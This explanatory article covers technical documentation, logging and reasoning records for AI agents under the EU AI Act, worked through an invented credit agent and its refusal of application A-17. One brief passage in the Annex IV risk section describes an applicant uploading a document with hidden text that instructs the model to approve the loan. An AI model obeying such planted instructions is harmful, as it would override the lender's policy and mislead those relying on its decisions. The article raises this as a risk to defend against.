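# Technical documentation and logging for AI systems, and whether an agent's reasoning can be recorded

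## Documentation, logs and reasons, with a running example

People use technical documentation and logs to find out what an AI system is and what it has done. Technical documentation covers the system's design, data, testing and controls. The builders write it before release and keep it current. A log is the system's automatic record of events while it runs. The European Union's AI Act requires both for high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to its strictest duties.

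For a conventional scoring model, these two records are largely enough to explain a result. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression, a formula that turns numbers such as income and debts into a score. Anyone with the weights from the documentation and the applicant's figures from the log can recalculate the score. In an AI agent, a model repeatedly chooses and carries out steps, such as searches or tool calls, toward a goal, and no formula on file links what the agent read to what it did. The action log is the part of the log that shows what the agent received, called, changed and returned. To learn why the agent acted, people look to a reasoning record, which is anything that someone keeps as an account of why it acted, whatever its form. An organisation can have excellent documentation and a complete action log and still be unable to say reliably why the agent acted.

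### What the records are for

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from a model of accountability in which an actor owes an account to a forum, which can discuss it and impose consequences. The proper contents of the record then depend a good deal on who the forum is. A regulator or auditor checking compliance wants to know whether the builders tested the system and whether it runs as they described. The operator's staff, who monitor the system, want to notice when its behaviour shifts. Someone whom the system has refused wants redress, and so needs grounds specific enough to dispute. After something has gone wrong, an investigator wants to reconstruct what happened.

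These people can't all use the same records. Cobbe and colleagues describe how regulators investigated Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women. One customer's record could hardly settle such a complaint, because investigators need to compare many decisions and learn how the system came to be built that way. Cobbe and colleagues argue that faults often start outside the model, in what an organisation uses it for or in a bad assumption at the design stage, so records have to cover the whole process from commissioning to consequences. A partial record can mislead investigators about where the fault lies.

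They also name "unwitting opacity", which is probably more common than concealment. The people responsible don't think to record something because nobody has told them it will matter. The opposite mistake, recording and disclosing everything, raises privacy concerns and can make the relevant page hard to find.

### How an agent works, and where it leaves text

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The idea of adding written reasoning to such a loop goes back at least to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as looking something up in Wikipedia. The reasoning helped the model track and revise its plan, and the actions brought in information it lacked.

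*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a current version in detail, the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A program on the customer's side, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The server converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens that the server turns back into text. That output is either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

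During each pass, the model may also write a chain of thought, which is text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. According to a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude may do this before its first tool request and again between calls, after reading the results.

The prompt, the tool request with its arguments, the tool's result, and the closing message all pass through the harness, where software can save them. Codex makes this easier because it resends the whole conversation with every request, so the latest request contains most of the history. Each tool result also carries the same identifier as the call that produced it, so a reader can match the two.

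A copy of what the customer sent is incomplete, though, because the server supplies the content of one part of the prompt, the system message. Also, when a conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in and produce in one call), Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. Anyone who saved only the last request would lose the readable version of the earlier steps, so it is safer to save each step as it happens.

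The chain of thought is difficult to record in readable form. In Bolin's example, the customer receives a short summary of it and a block of encrypted content that only the server can decrypt. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a similar arrangement. The visible text is a summary of Claude's reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and a setting can turn off even the summary. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which a customer can store for ten years but cannot read.

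The computation that produces all this text is not itself text, so a logger cannot simply copy it out as sentences. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, in a form inscrutable even to its developers. A chain of thought is another output of that computation, and it can omit some of what produced the action.

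### The credit agent and application A-17

The following case is invented. A lender builds a credit agent on a general-purpose model from another company, the model supplier, and can reach the model only through an API. The agent handles 2,000 applications a day, far more than the lender's staff could read. Application A-17 is for 12,000 euros. Partway through this application, the agent reads about an old default, a debt the applicant failed to pay on time but has since settled.

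| What the agent does on A-17 | Text that the lender can save |
|---|---|
| Reads the application form | The form, and the instructions sent along with it |
| Fetches a credit-bureau record | The request and the record that came back |
| Calls an affordability tool | The figures that went in and the result |
| Reads a bank-statement summary that mentions the old, settled default | The full summary, including the mention of the default |
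| Declines the application | The final message |
| May write a chain of thought before or between these steps | Depending on the supplier and the settings, a summary or nothing, plus an encrypted copy |

The technical documentation for this system would describe the agent's purpose, the model it runs on, the tools it can call, the lender's tests and the limits on what the agent may decide. It would be the same for A-17 as for every other application that day. A-17 would also have its own trace, which links all the logged events of that task by identifiers.

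*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in the record from whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. A trace can therefore look more complete than it is. If the lender's log holds only the time and the name of the affordability tool, it shows that the call happened, but nobody can tell which income figure went in or what came out. According to the paper, an audit needs the actions that matter under a given policy, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, but not every hidden state of the model.

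Suppose the lender has every row of the table on file in full. An investigator can then establish that the prompt mentioned the default when the model produced the refusal, and in that sense the agent read it. This doesn't settle whether the default caused the refusal, because the action log could be identical under several explanations. The affordability result might have led to a refusal by itself, with the default making no difference. The result might have been borderline, and the default led the model to refuse. The default and the affordability result might each have been enough alone. Or the refusal might have depended on something nobody has thought to look at, such as a phrase on the application form.

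Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same gap more generally when they reviewed 90 studies of agent logs in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. Logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep anything about reasoning or about the permissions under which an agent acted. They explain that software can observe a tool call as it happens, whereas reasoning has to be put into words before it can be recorded. Where the words are missing, some tools reconstruct a plausible line of reasoning from the inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that this reasoning is inferred after the run and is further from the evidence than anything the agent itself produced.

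*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to log reasoning traces too, including rejected plans and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". For A-17, that influence is the missing fact. But influence isn't an event that software can intercept, as a database query is. The lender can log the model's written reasoning, in which the model may or may not write that the default weighed on its decision. That text is evidence about the influence, but someone still has to establish how reliable it is.

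### Causal explanation and justification

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" could be asking for a causal explanation or a justification. A causal explanation is an account of what produced the decision. For A-17, it might be that the agent declined because the summary mentioned a default, and would have approved the loan without that mention. A justification is an account of why the decision is acceptable under a rule, whatever produced it. For A-17, it might be that the applicant's income after expenses falls short of what the lender requires for a loan of 12,000 euros. Both answers could be true of the same refusal.

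Philosophers have studied a similar distinction for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons for which someone acts, and reasons that merely explain the action. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister might introduce it only because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The same can happen without corruption. Someone may have two reasons to vacuum the house early, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson made an influential argument from cases like this that the reason a person acts on must differ from the other in being a cause of the action.

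A-17 fits this pattern whether or not a model has reasons in the way a person does. Suppose that the applicant's income is too low and that the lender's policy is to disregard settled defaults. The refusal is then justified, but the agent may still have declined because of the default. This applicant is not harmed, since a correct decision would also have been a refusal. But an agent that declines because of settled defaults would wrongly refuse the next applicant who has one and a sufficient income, and the lender could not detect this problem from a file of sound justifications.

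The third category, reasons that only explain, matters if the summary is wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she was unfaithful, though she never was. Similarly, if the applicant never defaulted, a false line in the summary can explain the refusal, since there was no default to explain it. The lender would then need to fix the tool that wrote the summary, but might spend weeks adjusting the agent if it didn't know about the error.

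In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that credit applicants need justification far more than technical explanation. Conventional scoring models, which are his subject, are usually explained with a list of weights (age contributed 40% to the rejection, for instance), and he argues that lay people can do little with it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not a record of which neurons fired, and he thinks a lender should give applicants the same kind of reasons. This seems right as a view about redress, because an applicant can dispute an income figure or the reading of a rule. It applies with more force to an agent, whose computation is even harder to read than a table of weights.

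The comparison with judges is limited, because courts do care about what caused a decision when they suspect a bribe, even if the judgment is well written. Justifications are also easy to produce. Górski himself expects that language models could write seemingly convincing ones from the case data, and he would support the models with a layer of logical rules because they sometimes present false information as fact.

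Recording reasons at the time of the decision helps somewhat. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to what material and with what limits. He wants whoever decides to record this when issuing the decision, because a reader cannot tell a later record, even an accurate one, from a rationalisation. If the lender asks its agent about A-17 a month after the refusal, it will get a fluent reply but cannot tell from that alone whether the reply is accurate or a rationalisation. An entry made on the day is better because nobody wrote it in response to the complaint. It can still be false, and Brandes says no check on the record alone can settle whether it is true, so the lender also needs evidence from outside the record.

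## Finding which rules apply, to whom and from when

Before the lender decides what to record about applications like A-17, it needs to know which records the law requires. Under the EU AI Act, it has to determine whether the agent is high-risk, which company holds which role, when the duties start, and what obligations its suppliers have to it. It makes sense to start with the risk category, because most of the Act's duties on documentation and logs apply only to high-risk systems.

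### Whether the credit agent is high-risk

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent check before sale. A system is also normally high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants.

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that financial companies have paid this point particular attention, since they already work under strict rules on such models. The credit agent falls under it. An agent that assessed only companies would not, because a natural person is a human being. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception for fraud detection. Adding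 a fraud check to the credit agent would not exempt it, though, because according to William Fry, another law firm, a system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does.

Which rules apply depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of that purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. A company therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by selling a general office agent, forbidding credit decisions in the terms of service, and leaving customers to do as they like. A disclaimer also isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the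 use it forbids. These guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from being classed as high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the exemption as covering systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act lists four situations: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, checking for departures from earlier decisions, and performing a preparatory task. An agent that only checked whether an application form was complete might qualify.

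The lender probably couldn't qualify for the exception by having the agent recommend refusals and an employee confirm them. With 2,000 applications a day, the agent's recommendation would settle most cases in practice. The Act also denies the exception to any Annex III system that profiles people, and profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. It is hard to see how an agent could assess an individual's credit without doing that. Even where the exception does apply, the provider must document why it applies before releasing the system.

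### Who is provider, deployer and model supplier

Under the Act, the lender is the provider of the credit agent because it developed the agent and puts it into service under its own name. The lender is also the deployer because it uses the agent in its own business. The model supplier is a provider of a general-purpose AI model.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent runs on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's supplier has duties for the model, while the agent's provider and deployer, which may be the same company, have duties for the agent as a system. The lender can't answer a request for technical documentation by referring to the model supplier, because the supplier didn't build the credit agent and knows nothing about the affordability tool, the bank-statement summaries or the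 lender's policy on settled defaults.

If a software company had instead built the agent and sold it to the lender for credit decisions, that company would be the provider and the lender only a deployer. Under Article 25(1), however, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that bought a general office agent and used it for loan applications would meet the last condition, and its compliance department might not notice.

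A lender that trains the supplier's model further on its own data could become a model provider too. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at more than one-third of the computing power used for the original training. Few lenders will come near that, though the figure is not legally binding and a court could choose another.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them with an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, such as the credit agent, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing compliance as reasons for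 the changes. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the new dates are fixed and no longer depend on those standards, so the lender can't count on more time if the standards are late again.

Other parts of the Act kept their original timetable. Model suppliers have had documentation duties since August 2025, and the transparency rules for systems that interact with people have applied since 2 August 2026. But the Act's logging requirement for high-risk systems (Article 12) would not yet apply to the agent if it refused A-17 today, in October 2026.

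Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act covers a high-risk system that was in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A lender that launches its agent in 2026 might hope to stay outside the high-risk duties for years.

Relying on this exemption seems unwise. The supplier may retire the model version, or the lender may add a tool or rewrite the instructions, and each time someone must decide whether the change was significant. To defend its position, the lender would also need good documentation of what the design was on 2 December 2027.

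### What other companies must hand over

The lender can document its own tools and tests, but it has only second-hand knowledge of the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that an agent's builder depends on the model supplier for information about the model's behaviour and limits, while the supplier can't foresee every risk of using the model in a particular agent with particular tools.

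Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus keeps an exemption for tools and components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how the publisher of a freely downloadable model is supposed to sign an agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system on it.

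Under Article 25(2), when somebody turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this includes providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A lender that adapts an office agent it bought should therefore read the vendor's terms first, because it could take on a provider's duties without any right to the vendor's documentation.

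Article 25(4) of the Act is the relevant provision for the credit agent as it stands, because the lender built a new system around an existing model. The provision starts to apply in December 2027, so until then the lender has to negotiate with the model's supplier for whatever it wants.

The model supplier's own documentation duties are already in force. Under Article 53, it must keep a file for the authorities containing the information listed in Annex XI, such as the model's design, training process, data and computing power. It must also give companies that build on the model the information listed in Annex XII, including the model's intended tasks, the uses the supplier permits, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to these duties published in July 2025, has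 a model documentation form that combines both lists and marks who each item is for. Suppliers who sign up to that part of the Code also commit to answering requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

This paperwork describes the model in general, not a particular run, so a supplier could complete the form and still return the chain of thought on A-17 as an encrypted block. If the lender wants more, it could use the written agreement to ask for notice before a model version changes, reasoning summaries that stay available, and a procedure to decrypt the reasoning in an investigation. It is doubtful that Article 25(4) entitles the lender to the decryption procedure, because the supplier only has to provide what the lender needs for compliance and could reply that the lender can comply without readable reasoning.

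A provider that fails to document or log a high-risk system faces fines under Article 99(4) of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the same tier. For small and mid-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 governs fines on model suppliers that breach Article 53. The often-quoted maximum of 35 million euros or 7% applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring, not to missing logs. The authority that asks the lender for its records will usually be the national financial supervisor.

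### Whether the Act fits agents at all

Legislators drafted most of these rules before capable agents existed. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. In their longer paper with Kolt, they trace the shortfall to three unstated assumptions: that a system's boundaries can be defined when it is released, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly among the companies involved.

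They object that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a clear standard of right and wrong answers, which many agent tasks lack. Credit fits the requirement better than most tasks, and they name conventional credit scoring as one where accuracy works well. But a lender could measure how often approved applicants repay and still learn little about whether the agent refused others for unacceptable reasons, such as defaults they had since settled.

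They also argue that the Act's article on human oversight treats stopping a system as straightforward, even though an agent may already have taken steps that nobody can undo. They think the article relies too much on human attention and too little on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. This is a fair criticism of the oversight article, though the Act requires automatic logs elsewhere.

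Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's basic design, arguing that legislators deliberately regulated AI systems by function so that they wouldn't need to rewrite the definitions for each new architecture. An agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Its legal treatment depends on where it operates, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs is subject to all the high-risk duties, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats the existing definitions as covering agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

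It is a good reply to anyone who claims that the Act doesn't cover agents. The lender can't avoid the high-risk duties by saying that it runs an agent rather than a scoring model. But Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies. They object that its requirements are hard to meet or don't address what matters. Nannini and colleagues come close to agreeing. They found no official guidance specific to agents as of early 2026, and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. For the lender, the dispute is less about whether to keep records than about whether fully compliant records will be useful.

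### Records under other regimes

A lender that operates outside the EU will find that other governments ask for different records, and some only recommend them.

In 2024, Colorado legislators passed Senate Bill 24-205, a law on AI in consequential decisions, including lending. The original version required deployers to assess a system's impact and keep the assessments. Legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026 and debated replacing it, so a lender should check its duties in the current statute, not in summaries of the 2024 text. California's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making in 2025 that cover decisions to grant or refuse loans. However, the state's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs, so the regulations may not apply to much of a loan file.

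Loan screening is a "high-impact" use under South Korea's AI Basic Act. Operators of high-impact systems must prepare and keep documents that show what they did to make the system safe and reliable.

China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, from the standards committee TC260, recommends logging both system and user activity. The framework is voluntary, but China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also voluntary, advises organisations to extend identity management to cover agents, in order to track what each agent does and who is accountable for it.

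| Regime | Who | What record | How long | In force when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding) | Provider | Technical documentation, and the logs it controls | Documentation for 10 years, logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding) | Deployer | The logs it controls | At least six months | The same dates |
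| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (binding) | Model supplier | Annex XI and Annex XII documentation | 10 years for suppliers that follow the Code of Practice | Since 2 August 2025, with a transition for older models |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 24-205 as first passed (law) | Deployer | Impact assessments | At least three years after final use | Start moved to 30 June 2026; check for later changes |
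| California, privacy regulations (binding) | Businesses that automate significant decisions | Risk assessments | Five years, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer | 1 January 2026; rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (binding) | Operators of high-impact AI | Documents on safety and reliability measures | No period in the Act itself | Since 22 January 2026 |
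| China, TC260 framework (guidance) | Operators of large-model services | Logs of system and user activity | At least six months for network logs, under the Cybersecurity Law | Published in 2025 |
| Singapore, framework for agentic AI (guidance) | Organisations that use agents | Agent identities that let staff trace behaviour | No legal period | Published in 2026 |

Researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on safety research priorities, and also drew up ten principles for managing agents. Under the principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. The group sees regulators converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident (so that anyone can detect a later change) and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions.

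Advice seems to be converging here more than law is. The duties in the table from Colorado, California and South Korea concern assessments and safety measures, and a company could meet them all without logging any tool calls. Article 12 of the EU Act requires automatic logs but doesn't mention tamper-evidence.

The principle is more useful as a way to divide responsibilities. The developer of an agent should build logging into it, and the deployer should protect the logs and set up alerts on them. Where several agents or organisations are involved, the operator of the software that coordinates them should keep the records coherent across the boundaries. The lender does all three jobs for the credit agent, so it alone is responsible if the log of A-17 stops at the affordability tool.

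## Drawing up and maintaining the technical documentation

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 11* requires the lender, as provider, to finish the credit agent's technical documentation before the agent goes into service and to keep it up to date afterwards. The file must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and give the authorities enough information to check this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine points, which apply as far as they are relevant to the system.

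For credit systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements before release) without any outside body. A supervisor might first open the lender's file years later, perhaps because of a complaint, so the file has to make sense even if the people who wrote it have left.

*Documentación técnica* (2025), a guide from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, goes through Annex IV item by item and lists what a provider should write under each. It is one of 16 guides that came out of a Spanish pilot with companies. According to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the guides are not binding and the agency will revise them to reflect the Omnibus. The worked examples in *Documentación técnica* are a system for promoting employees and one for awarding public aid, so the lender has to work out where prompts,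 tools and memory belong.

### Purpose, versions and parts

Point 1 of Annex IV is a general description of the system. It covers the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version, the software and other AI systems that the system interacts with, the hardware, the user interface and the instructions for the deployer.

AESIA advises providers to describe the use, its context and its conditions. "Assists with lending" would be too vague, because it could also cover setting credit limits or collecting debts. The lender should state which loans the agent handles, for whom, and which decisions it may make alone. Annex IV requires the provider to describe accuracy and risks in relation to the intended purpose, so much of the file depends on this entry.

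An agent's version is harder to identify than a conventional program's. The credit agent's behaviour depends on the model, the tools, the settings, the harness and the system prompt, which contains the lender's standing instructions to the model. Someone in the credit department might edit one sentence of the prompt through a web form and change hundreds of decisions without touching any program code. AESIA recommends recording the name, version and dates of every software component, with a table that links each version of the system to the versions of its components. The table should also include the prompt, even though it isn't software in the usual sense.

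AESIA also wants a diagram of all the components that marks each one as AI or as an ordinary algorithm. The affordability tool would be marked as an ordinary algorithm because it only does arithmetic. If a second language model writes the bank-statement summaries, the diagram would show that the text it writes feeds into another model's decision. An investigator who suspected that the default on A-17 never happened would then know to check the summaries.

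The lender might later split the work among sub-agents, with one reading documents and another making the decision. The file would then need to include each sub-agent's prompt, model and permissions, and describe what passes between them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, an article on a legal commentary site, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat connected agents as one system if their joint output serves a high-risk purpose. The lender therefore couldn't leave the document-reading agent out of the file just because it makes no decisions.

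### The general logic and the designers' reasons

Point 2 covers how the provider built the system. Under 2(b), the lender must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". It must therefore explain its own design decisions, such as why it uses an agent and why its policy is to disregard settled defaults. Annex IV does not require it to explain why the agent refused A-17 or any other application. A supervisor could learn from a good file what the lender instructed the agent to do about settled defaults and how well this worked in tests, but not what happened with A-17.

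Even the general logic of an agent is difficult to write down, because there is no formula to print. The lender can describe the loop, the tools and the instructions, but not how the model weighs an old default against an income figure. It can at least separate what the code enforces from what the lender only requests in the prompt. If the harness blocks every approval above 25,000 euros, the lender can state the limit as a fact about the system. If only a sentence in the prompt tells the model to disregard settled defaults, the accurate entry is that the lender instructs the model to disregard them, not that it does, together with a test result that shows how often it fails to.

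The same item requires the provider to explain what the system is designed to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters". In a language model, "parameters" usually means the billions of internal numbers that training produces, which nobody could explain one by one. AESIA's example suggests a more manageable reading, in which the parameters are the model's inputs. The provider of an AI system that controls an insulin pump would explain why the model uses blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar but not blood oxygen, which is hard to measure precisely. The lender could likewise list the facts about an applicant that the agent may consider and those that the lender withholds, with reasons.

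Providers must also record trade-offs between the Act's requirements. In AESIA's public-aid example, the designers accept slightly more awards to ineligible families so that the system wrongly excludes fewer eligible ones. The lender might send borderline applications to staff, which takes longer but should prevent some wrong refusals.

### Tools, permissions, memory and the supplier's model

Under point 2(c) of Annex IV, the provider describes the architecture and how the components feed into each other. The annex doesn't mention tool permissions, but a description of an agent would be badly incomplete without them. A bare list of tools wouldn't distinguish one that reads a credit-bureau record from one that can close a customer's account. For each tool, the lender should record what it can read or change, under whose credentials, how often the agent may call it and which actions need a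 person's approval.

If the agent keeps notes between applications, the lender should also document what the notes contain, how long they are kept, and whether a note about one applicant can end up in the prompt for another. These notes could lead the same version of the agent to treat two identical applications differently because of what it processed in between. If the agent has no such memory, the lender should record that, so that an investigator doesn't have to rule it out.

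The supplier's model belongs under 2(a), on pre-trained systems from third parties. AESIA advises providers to record why they chose the model, what they did about its drawbacks, its version, where its documentation is, and whether its supplier developed it with high-risk uses in mind. The lender doesn't hold the training data that 2(d) covers, so it will depend on what the supplier provides under Annex XII. It does control some data, such as the test applications and any sample decisions in the prompt. The samples need the same care as training data, because if every sample refusal involves a default, the model may follow that pattern instead of the policy.

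The model may also change while its name stays the same. Suppliers often offer a general name that points to the current version, along with dated names for particular versions. If the lender records only the general name, its file will still look correct after an update, but the test results in it will describe the previous version. The lender should therefore use and record the dated name. Even then, the supplier might alter safety filters or other software around the model. To detect such changes, the lender can run a fixed set of old applications every night and investigate if the decisions shift when nothing in the file has changed.

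Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, which maps the Act's requirements to verification methods. They want version control to make earlier states of a system fully traceable and reproducible. The lender can restore last year's prompt, tools and settings, but it has no copy of the model, so it cannot run the old agent again once the supplier retires that version. This is a good reason to test thoroughly while the version is available and to keep the full results.

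### Oversight, testing and risk

Annex IV covers human oversight in points 2(e) and 3. The provider must assess the oversight measures the system needs, including those that help the deployer's staff interpret its output. AESIA suggests telling staff about the system's typical errors and their causes, giving them examples of cases it gets wrong, and warning them about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without much thought. For the credit agent, the lender should also document who can stop it, what happens to half-finished applications, and which steps nobody can reverse, such as sending a refusal letter.

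Under 2(g), the file must include the test procedures, the data, the measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". AESIA recommends adding the versions of the system and the data to each report, and testing the components separately and then together. The supplier's benchmark scores can't replace these tests, because they describe the model without the lender's prompt, tools or applicants.

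An agent may decide the same application differently on two runs, so the lender should run each test case several times and report how often the results disagree. It can also test whether a particular detail, such as a settled default, affects the decision by running pairs of applications that are identical except that one mentions it. These tests measure how the agent behaves across many cases, though they can't determine what happened in A-17.

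Discrimination is harder to measure. AESIA's options include disparate impact, which compares the rates of favourable decisions for different groups, and the equal-opportunity difference, which compares those rates only among people who deserved a favourable decision. For loans, the second measure requires knowing who would have repaid, which the lender can't observe for people it refused. This limitation belongs under point 4 of Annex IV, which covers why the chosen measures suit the system.

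Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system, and point 3 requires a description of the foreseeable unintended outcomes. AESIA's example of such an outcome is a system that denies aid to an eligible family because their data are incomplete. An agent can fail in more ways. The affordability tool might time out and the agent might decide without it, or an applicant might upload a document with hidden text that instructs the model to approve the loan. The defence against hidden instructions also belongs under cybersecurity, in point 2(h).

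Point 7 is a list of the harmonised standards that the provider applied. These are European technical standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. None were available when AESIA wrote its guide in December 2025. A provider without such standards must describe its own solutions in detail, so the lender has more to write while the standards are delayed. Point 8 is a copy of the declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally states that the system complies.

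Point 9 is the plan for monitoring the agent in use. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk duties for the credit agent begin. The lender could start by tracking the share of applications refused, the rate of tool failures, how often staff overturn a decision, and the nightly test results.

### Five entries for the credit agent

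The lender and the following entries are invented. The weak versions contain nothing obviously false, but they would be of little use to someone investigating A-17.

| Annex IV item | Weak entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a), purpose and version | AI assistant for lending, latest version. | Decides applications from individuals for unsecured loans of 1,000 to 25,000 euros. Refers applications with missing income data to staff. Not for business loans, credit limits or debt collection. Release 3.2, in service since 1 September 2026. Differs from 3.1 only in the prompt. |
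| 2(a), third-party model | Uses a leading language model through an API. | Uses the supplier's model under its dated name, without further training. We chose it over two others because it misread the fewest bank statements. The supplier gives 90 days' notice before it retires a version but no notice of changes to its filters. We rerun 300 fixed applications every night. |
| 2(b), design choice | The agent disregards settled defaults. | We disregard settled defaults because they added little to our predictions of repayment once we knew income and current debts. Prompt version 14 instructs the model accordingly. No code enforces this, because the statement summary can mention a default in free text. Test T-8 measures how often the instruction fails. |
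| 2(c), tools and permissions | Connects to internal and external data sources. | Bureau lookup: read only, one call per application. Affordability tool: fixed formula, no AI. Statement summariser: a second language model with its own prompt, version 6. Decision tool: records approve, decline or refer, and cannot change the amount. No memory between applications and no sub-agents. |
| 2(g), testing | Extensive testing showed 96% accuracy. | T-8, 4 August 2026, release 3.2, data set D-5. We took 500 applications without a default, added a settled one to a copy of each, and ran every version ten times. In 4 pairs, most runs approved the original and declined the copy. The reverse never happened. Our limit was 5 pairs. Signed by the head of credit risk. |

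The test entry is useful even though the agent passed. Suppose 100 of the day's 2,000 applications mention a settled default. If the agent makes errors on these at the same rate as in the test, it will refuse nearly one applicant a day in breach of the lender's policy. The lender may have accepted this, but the entry shows that it knew about the problem, and A-17 could be one of those cases. The figure "96% accuracy" includes none of this information, and it doesn't make clear what the agent was accurate about.

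### Checking the file against the running agent

Technical documentation can contain every item in Annex IV and still be wrong. Buscemi and colleagues divide their verification methods into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Four of their five methods for technical documentation are controls, in which an assessor checks that the provider has documented the purpose, connected the design to risks and requirements, described the data, and mapped its evidence to the legal duties. The fifth, which covers performance and validation evidence, is a test.

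AESIA's checklist leaves even more to the company. According to Mondaq, the company rates the maturity of its own measures in a spreadsheet, which generates a plan for improving them. This may help a company organise the work, but a careless team could give itself a high rating for an outdated architecture diagram.

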